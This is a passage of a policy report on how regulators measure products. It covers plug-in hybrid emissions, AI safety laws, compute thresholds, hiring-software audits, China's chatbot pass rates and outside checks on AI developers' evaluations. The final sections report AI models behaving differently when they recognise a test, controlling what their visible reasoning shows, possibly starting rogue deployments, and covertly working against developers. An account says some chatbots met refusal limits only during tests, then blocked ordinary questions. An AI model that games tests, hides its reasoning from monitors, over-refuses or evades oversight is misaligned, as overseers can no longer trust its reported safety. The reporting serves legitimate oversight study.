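The second correction was due on 29 November 2026. One day earlier, the Commission proposed to postpone it until 1 January 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km. The Commission called this a "temporary short-term flexibility" to let manufacturers invest in better hybrids, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). From 2030, the Commission plans to update the assumed share regularly using real driving data.

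The freeze is not yet final, and the member states or the Parliament can still object. According to Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026), the Commission is consulting member states through its Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles and wants the change to apply retroactively from 29 November. LeRaffl gives 8 December as the date of the committee's vote.

The carmakers got most of what they wanted, but they did not persuade the Commission that the road data were wrong, and it still plans to use those data from 2030. The range condition may encourage bigger batteries, although the formula already rewarded them. Öko-Institut and its research partners estimated that suspending the corrections could add as much as 25 million tonnes of CO2 in Germany alone.

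### When outside measurement is enough

The evidence on plug-in hybrids is better than what West Virginia University had. It covers hundreds of thousands of cars instead of three, and carmakers are legally required to collect it. Yet the university's tests led to the collapse of Volkswagen's diesel business in the United States, while the hybrid data have so far led to only a partial correction.

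One difference is that Volkswagen had broken the law, whereas a carmaker whose hybrids emit six times their official figure has usually followed the rules. An enforcement agency can act against a violation on its own authority, but changing a lenient rule takes a political decision, and every carmaker that benefits from the rule can lobby against it. The on-road allowance went through the same kind of vote by member states, several of which have large car industries. California's regulator could also withhold approval until it got an answer, leverage that the Commission gave up for the hybrids.

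Outside measurement therefore seems good at showing that an official number is wrong, but to have much less influence on what replaces it. Industry objections had most of their effect on the replacement, by delaying or weakening a correction that carmakers could no longer prevent. Similarly, the on-road test survived, but its limit started at 168 mg/km instead of the 128 mg/km the Commission had proposed.

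A regulator could reduce the room for such bargaining by agreeing on the correction before anyone knows which carmakers it will hurt. EU law already requires the Commission to assess, by the end of 2026, a mechanism that would use fuel-meter data to adjust each carmaker's CO2 performance from 2030. In the version the ICCT favours, a carmaker would face a proportionally lower target if the gap between its real and official emissions grew. If the gap went from 18% to 25%, a target of 93.6 g/km would become 93.6 × 1.18/1.25, or about 88.4. The carmaker would gain nothing from a car that improved only in the laboratory. However, the rule would leave the original 18% gap in place, and for plug-in hybrids the starting gap would be several hundred per cent unless the EU first corrected the assumed share of electric driving.

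## What AI laws require developers to evaluate, and what developers have rejected

Car and bank regulators specified what to measure, but most AI laws require the developer of a powerful model to evaluate it for dangerous abilities and let the developer choose the test. A developer's own metric therefore often becomes the official one, which leaves developers with little to reject. In public, they have mostly objected to audits, penalties and legal duties, or to the amount of computing power that brings a model under a law. Legislators in California and New York weakened their bills in ways the industry wanted. New York City's law on hiring software and China's standard for chatbots do specify a metric, but in both places companies control much of what goes into it.

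### Laws that leave the test to the developer

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", which include damage to democracy, the economy or public security. A model qualifies if it reaches a defined level of capability or if the European Commission designates it, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Its developer must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The act does not name a particular test or set a pass mark.

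A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 adds detail. A company that signs its safety chapter must assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company decides how much risk is acceptable and explains its reasoning to the EU's AI Office in a report. It must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission.

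The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, order the developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information. The AI Office can therefore run its own test if it distrusts the developer's, as long as it has staff with the necessary skills. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

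California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and which results they would consider concerning. They must also publish a summary of their assessment with each new model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York has amended the act, and it now closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

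| Law | Who chooses the test | Who runs it | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it signed the code; the Commission may also test | The AI Office; the code requires at most a public summary | Orders to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and fines |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer, with outside evaluators if it wishes | The public sees a summary; the state also gets summaries for models in internal use | No set consequence for a bad result; up to $1 million for breaking the law or the developer's own framework |
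| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer, with outside evaluators if it wishes | The public sees a summary | No set consequence for a bad result; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

Illinois has since passed a similar law that also requires independent third-party audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* calls its main distinguishing feature.

Lawmakers have a good reason not to write a particular test into law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that they should begin by requiring transparency, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. California's disengagement count took about a decade to go out of date, but a test of an AI model can go out of date in a year, once new models answer nearly every question correctly.

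But a law that holds developers to their own promises rewards vague promises. Suppose two companies each train a model that scores 55% on a test of bioweapons knowledge. One company's framework rules out releasing any model that scores above 50%, while the other company's framework promises "appropriate safeguards" for worrying results. If both release their models, only the first has clearly broken its framework. The second may have been equally reckless, but a prosecutor would have trouble proving it.

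An early dispute in California was about this kind of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, Fortune reported. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that it rated as highly capable of cyberattacks, and the group said OpenAI had left out safeguards that its own framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed this one could not. OpenAI may well have meant that, but it had written the rule, run the tests and interpreted both. Only the state attorney general can take such a dispute to court.

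### Who would test under the bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that sets up evaluations and can block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by early December 2026.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally or released. The government would set standards that models must meet, see the results first-hand and have the power to block a release. This is the closest American counterpart to the Federal Reserve's stress test, which the regulator runs itself. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait at the current pace of AI progress.

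Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private "independent verification organizations" would test the model and the regulator would rely on their findings, so a bad enough result could keep the model off the market.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on such organizations but sets no binding federal safety standards. Under an earlier version, which Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, a large developer would have needed a certificate that it complied with a framework it chose itself. It could have earned the certificate by faithfully following a weak framework. Only a "very large" developer would have needed a licensed organization to judge whether its safety practices were adequate, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's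 Best*. The July bill also exempted assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests, as PolicyRisk's *HR9925* notes, so the public would have seen little of the evidence.

OpenAI's own proposal for a federal framework would also rely on private assessors. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated copy of the proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology commented that this would mean building a new profession to examine roughly five companies. It thought government testing could be faster and more independent. The proposal's strength would also depend on the staff and tools of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models.

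For now the federal government relies on companies' promises. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball described it as a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Two weeks before the companies signed, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to make audits mandatory and let the government set the standards. The groups argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

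### Objections to counting computing power

Although these laws leave the safety test open, most of them fix the amount of computation that brings a model within their scope. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is ten times higher. Training a language model takes roughly

C = 6ND

operations. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) that it uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces of text, called tokens, in its training. Each parameter takes about two operations to process a token and about four more to learn from it.

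Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU threshold. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, yet DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1 on most of the tests it ran.

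This supports Sara Hooker's complaint about validity in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, who then led a research lab at the developer Cohere, argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and called the existing thresholds "shortsighted". The paper instead proposed a threshold that moves over time, combined with other measures of risk.

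The threshold does lose validity quickly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched two years later with an eighth as many, 1.25 × 10²⁴. Developers can also improve a trained model's performance by letting it reason for longer before it answers, and the threshold does not account for this.

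Heim and Koessler (2024) defended training compute as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, but nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. EU law uses its compute threshold much as they suggest. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is exceptionally safe, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. The threshold's flaws are therefore less serious than those of a pass mark, as long as the Commission uses its power to designate models.

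Governor Gavin Newsom raised an objection similar to Hooker's in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill. He warned in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but imposes lighter duties on companies above it.

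New York changed how its RAISE Act identifies large developers. The original act used their spending on computation, while the amended act uses revenue and covers fewer companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Revenue is easier to check because it appears in a company's accounts, but it has less to do with danger. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and $50 million in revenue could train one of the world's most capable models and avoid most of the duties. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have avoided this problem. It sorted developers by their spending on AI development, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

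### Why Meta and xAI rejected parts of the EU code

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and objected to the copyright provisions.

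Neither company complained that a measurement was misleading. xAI accepted the one chapter that deals with dangerous abilities, and Kaplan objected to how much the code demanded. Kaplan may have been objecting partly to the independent evaluators, since the act itself lets developers choose between internal and external testing, but did not name any test in the statement.

Meta's refusal to sign the code also had less effect than refusing to file a disengagement report would have had in California. Meta still has to evaluate any model that the act covers and show the Commission by other means that it complies. The Commission said that companies that don't sign could expect more requests for information. The public and the AI Office mainly lose the ability to hold Meta to the code's more specific commitments, such as outside testing.

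The Commission did not rewrite the code to win Meta over. Kaplan had also cited a letter in which more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the act. The duties on general-purpose models started on schedule, in August 2025, but the EU later postponed the separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring or credit decisions. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates as December 2027 for those systems and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

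### What the industry won in California and New York

American developers had more influence because they objected while the laws were still bills. California's SB 1047 would have required yearly third-party audits and let the state's attorney general sue a developer before its model had caused any harm. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to drop the power to sue before harm occurred and rely more on liability afterward. Legislators adopted much of what Anthropic asked for, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

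SB 53 also contained an audit requirement at first. The legislature removed it in September 2025, after technology companies had argued for years that such audits were too burdensome. OpenAI went further and asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state law if they had signed the EU code or had a testing agreement with CAISI. The final law includes a much narrower version that lets the state accept reports filed under equivalent federal rules about safety incidents.

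These were objections to being regulated, or to being regulated twice. An audit requirement doesn't specify a metric, and a company can oppose audits even if it thinks its own tests are excellent. But removing the audits did affect the quality of the numbers. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, and a developer can comply by reporting that none did.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It would also have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. She said in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations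 "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Hochul had a point, because "unreasonable risk" is hard to test for. New York could have addressed this by specifying some tests, but it adopted most of California's approach, which specifies none. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the result as narrower and less punitive than the June bill. California's law doesn't require that a third party be able to repeat a developer's tests, which would have made the results easier to check without prescribing a metric. New York's financial regulator could still restore some of what the bill lost, since the amended act gives it broad power to write rules.

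### A government evaluation of DeepSeek

Governments publish few evaluations of particular models, so developers have had few chances to dispute one. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's safeguards.

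DeepSeek had reported more favorable results two weeks earlier in a paper in *Nature*. The company described the safety of an earlier version of R1 as moderate and similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It said the system was considerably safer with a separate filter that screens the questions and answers on DeepSeek's service. The paper shows what a developer could object to, though it was not a reply to CAISI.

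Both results could be accurate. CAISI tested downloaded copies of the model, which run without DeepSeek's filter. A customer of DeepSeek's own service would have had more protection than the 94% figure indicates. But anyone can download the model, and a criminal would be unlikely to add a filter. So the right measurement depends on whether the regulator is worried about the company's service or the model itself.

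CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and was comparing a Chinese company with its American rivals, so outsiders had reason to check its work. They could check part of it, because the model and some of the tests were public, although CAISI also used private tests. If only the developer had been able to run the model, outsiders would have had to trust either CAISI or the company.

### New York City's impact ratio

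In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that specifies a metric for auditing hiring software. An employer that uses such software to screen candidates must have had an independent auditor examine it within the past year for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity, and must publish a summary of the audit. The main figure is the impact ratio, the share of a group that the software selects divided by the share for the group it selects most often. If it selects 20% of women and 30% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. The city sets no pass mark, but federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

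The ratio is unreliable for small groups. Suppose the software gives men and women the same 25% chance of being selected. If 50 men and 50 women apply, the lower selection rate will be less than 0.8 times the higher one about half the time, just by chance. With 1,000 of each, this would happen less than 1% of the time. After public comments on its draft rules, the city let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is one of the few cases in which a comment about an AI metric led a regulator to change the measurement itself. The change only partly solves the problem, because 2% of applicants may be one person at a small employer and thousands at a large one.

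Several employers that use the same software can also pool their data in one audit, which can hide disparities at individual employers. For example, the software might select 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women at one employer, and 200 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women at another. The impact ratio would be 0.67 for women at the first employer and 0.67 for men at the second. The pooled data would show 500 of 2,000 men and 500 of 2,000 women selected, so the published ratio would be 1.0.

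Few employers seem to publish a ratio at all, and this has mattered more than these flaws. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices telling candidates about the software.

The study can't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, and the investigators may have missed documents that were hard to find. The city's rules also give employers a lot of discretion. They cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 45% and an interview 55% is therefore not covered, but it would need an audit if it reversed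 the weights. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that has decided the law doesn't apply. Uber also decided in 2016 that California's rules didn't apply to it, but its cars were visible on the street.

An employer with a bad ratio also has a reason to stay silent. A rejected candidate could use a published ratio of 0.67 in a discrimination lawsuit, whereas the city's fine is $500 for a first violation and at most $1,500 for each later one. Dye's model, in which companies with bad results hide among those with nothing to report, fits well here because outsiders don't know which employers have had an audit, so they can't take a missing report as a sign of a bad ratio.

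The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. That approach was unlikely to work, because candidates usually can't tell that software ranked their applications. When state auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, staff sent 75% of them to the wrong place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

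### China's pass rates

China has come closest to requiring chatbots to reach set scores on a test. Companies must register a public chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launching it. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), written by a national standards committee, sets out what they should test before registering. A national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025.

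| What the company tests | Smallest sample in the 2024 document | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

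The two refusal tests work well together because a company that built a model to refuse everything would pass the first but fail the second. The disengagement count had no second measure to discourage this kind of gaming. Regulators elsewhere could copy the paired tests.

The main weakness is that the company writes the questions. The document lists 31 kinds of risk and requires at least 50 questions on each of 17 of them and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums total 1,130, so in a bank of 2,000 questions the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 83% of the required questions and to all of the other 870, because the company made those easy. Its overall pass rate is (0.83 × 1,130 + 870)/2,000, or 90.4%, just above the pass mark. The company could also write easy questions on the required subjects.

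Officials therefore test the models too. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024) reported that officials put batches of questions to models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. An employee of one company said its model failed at first for reasons that were not very clear, and passed months later after some guessing and advice from other companies. Companies filtered their training data and added systems that replaced problematic answers as the models produced them.

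One developer told the newspaper that a model has to answer during the official tests, but that nobody is watching once it is in public use. The developer said some companies then blocked every question about President Xi Jinping to avoid trouble. If that is true, these chatbots met the 5% limit on needless refusals only during the tests, much as Volkswagen's diesels met the emissions limit only in the laboratory. But the account comes from a single anonymous developer, and the regulator doesn't publish test results that could confirm it. The authorities had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, so companies could satisfy the regulator, but that count doesn't measure how safe the services were.

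China softened its regulation on generative AI before it took effect, though the changes concerned legal duties, not pass rates. The April 2023 draft said that content should be true and accurate, and gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. After a public consultation, the final version called for companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy and dropped the deadline.

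The pass rates also measure a different kind of safety from the kind American and European laws mainly address. Eight of the 31 risks fall under violations of "core socialist values", such as content that undermines state power, and most of the rest concern discrimination, commercial misconduct and other people's rights. The document advises companies to watch for models that could deceive humans, copy themselves, or help someone make malware or biological weapons, but it sets no question bank or pass mark for any of these risks.

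## Can AI developers' own safety evaluations be checked?

Outsiders can check some of what AI developers publish about the safety of their models, but usually only if the developer gives them access. During 2026, evaluators with access to private records at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the companies' accounts and added important facts to them. The public sees much less, because both companies can redact the evidence. Access also doesn't guarantee a valid test, because a model's score depends on how hard the testers tried, and the model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

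### The measures developers write for themselves

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran and the results. Most large developers also have a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities they watch for and sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is low. The law now requires some of these documents, but the developers still choose the metrics in them.

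In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that, given suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI both set the threshold and judged whether Astra met it. The rating is more believable than a low one would have been because it committed OpenAI to stronger safeguards, although a reputation for technical power can also attract customers.

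Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, similarly defines "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework and judges whether its models have reached them. The table applies the four questions about substitute figures to the three companies. METR, named in the table, is a non-profit that evaluates AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports.

| Question | Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra | Google DeepMind's capability levels |
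|---|---|---|---|
| Who defined the measure? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| Who holds the raw data? | Anthropic, which showed METR a private version and other records | OpenAI | Google, which gave METR access to an internal model in early 2026 |
| Can an outsider recompute the result? | Not from the public version | Only in part, because safeguards on the released model may block the tests | Only in part, by running public tests on released models |
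| What is the penalty for a false report? | Up to $1 million under California's SB 53 | The same | The same |

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A company can therefore be badly wrong about its model without breaking the law.

METR has produced the closest thing to a common measure. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Readers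 could not have reached this finding from the companies' own system cards, which define their terms differently. However, each company approved what METR could disclose about that company.

### What METR found behind Anthropic's risk reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Much of the evidence came from non-public tests and a survey of Anthropic's own staff. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are poor at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

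METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. But it wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how a public summary can be accurate and still leave out what matters most. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures,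 whereas a reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined a much lower number, such as 1.3.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was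 an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

So even evaluators with eleven weeks of unusual access could not say with confidence whether the true figure was above or below two. The public has less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't redo the estimate.

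### Tests and thresholds that developers retire

A developer can drop or rewrite its own metric at any time. It often has a good reason, because AI tests quickly become too easy. A low score on a hard test is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Once models get nearly everything right, the test is saturated, and the developer can no longer use the score to judge how far above the danger level a model might be.

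By late 2025 Anthropic had reported that its models were close to the ceiling on all its tests of AI research ability. Outsiders could not directly confirm this because many of the tests were private, but it was believable because models were also reaching the ceiling on public tests. The high scores help explain why Anthropic relied on a staff survey the following February. The survey was worse than the tests in one respect, because it depended on the opinions of people who work for the company.

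Faulty questions are another reason to retire a test. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems it had helped select in 2024. OpenAI had found grading errors that rejected correct solutions and signs that models had seen the answers in training. Anyone can confirm the grading errors because the problems and their grading code are public. It is harder to confirm that models saw the answers because developers don't publish their training data, but a model that reproduces the original solution word for word has probably seen it.

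Outside evaluators have the same difficulty. METR's time-horizon benchmark measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human would need for them. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* reported that METR removed flawed tasks and added longer ones in early 2026. It estimated that the horizon was now growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. If a model's horizon rises after such a revision, the cause could be the model or the changed task list. Running older models on the new tasks separates the two, much as a year of overlap would have done for California's disengagement count.

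A company's decision to rewrite its safety thresholds is harder to judge than a decision to retire a test. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its framework tracks, and said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and other policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while competitors continued. No outside measurement could confirm either company's reason, because both are judgements about policy.

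Outsiders can at least check when a developer changes its safety requirements. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard in its framework to exclude some threats from insiders, about a week before it released the first model it applied the standard to. The change may have been sensible, but a company that rewrites a requirement just before it has to meet it should expect suspicion. Outsiders could see the change because Anthropic publishes dated versions of its framework, as Waymo does with its crash data.

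### Why a valid result is harder to get than for a car

Waymo can count past crashes, but an AI developer usually wants to know what a model could or would do in situations that have not yet occurred. The answer depends partly on who tests the model.

In April 2025 METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models and expected higher scores with more effort to draw out their abilities, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Allowing more attempts can raise a score substantially. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 10%. A tester who allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Better instructions and tools can raise the score further. A developer that hopes for a low score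 has a reason to stop early, and readers can't tell whether it did unless the system card describes the effort in detail.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI that demonstrated this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers would measure a rate of 1%, a fifth of the real one. Volkswagen's cars also performed differently in tests, but that was because the company had written software to detect them. In an AI model, the difference can arise during training without anyone intending it, so an honest developer can publish a misleading number.

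Tests can miss rare misbehaviour even if the model never recognises that it is being tested. If testers run 1,000 tasks and see no misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000. At that rate, ten million tasks would produce about 30,000 incidents.

Evaluators have partly made up for these problems by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. But in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. It added that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Outsiders may therefore gain access to models' chains of thought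 at a time when these are becoming less useful.

The timing of a test also matters. Outside evaluators have often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a developer is still using a model internally. Many also depend as much on the developer's monitoring and procedures as on the model. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, each sent an employee to test OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks. METR reported in October 2026 that the two had found several new vulnerabilities, which a test of the finished model would have missed.

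### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give METR staff "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six METR employees have company equipment and desks at Anthropic, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions.

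A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The terms in the table come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the other agreements.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | What may limit the public's view |
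|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce, a research non-profit, for six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
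| METR, in two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), then monitoring | The first assessment covers a single training run |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but these terms fall short, and Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody had access to the company's internal messages and that only two of the evaluators seemed free to talk to employees. This is a serious limitation because evaluators can't request documents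 they don't know exist, and employees are the people most likely to mention them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could leave Apollo without a firm conclusion.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

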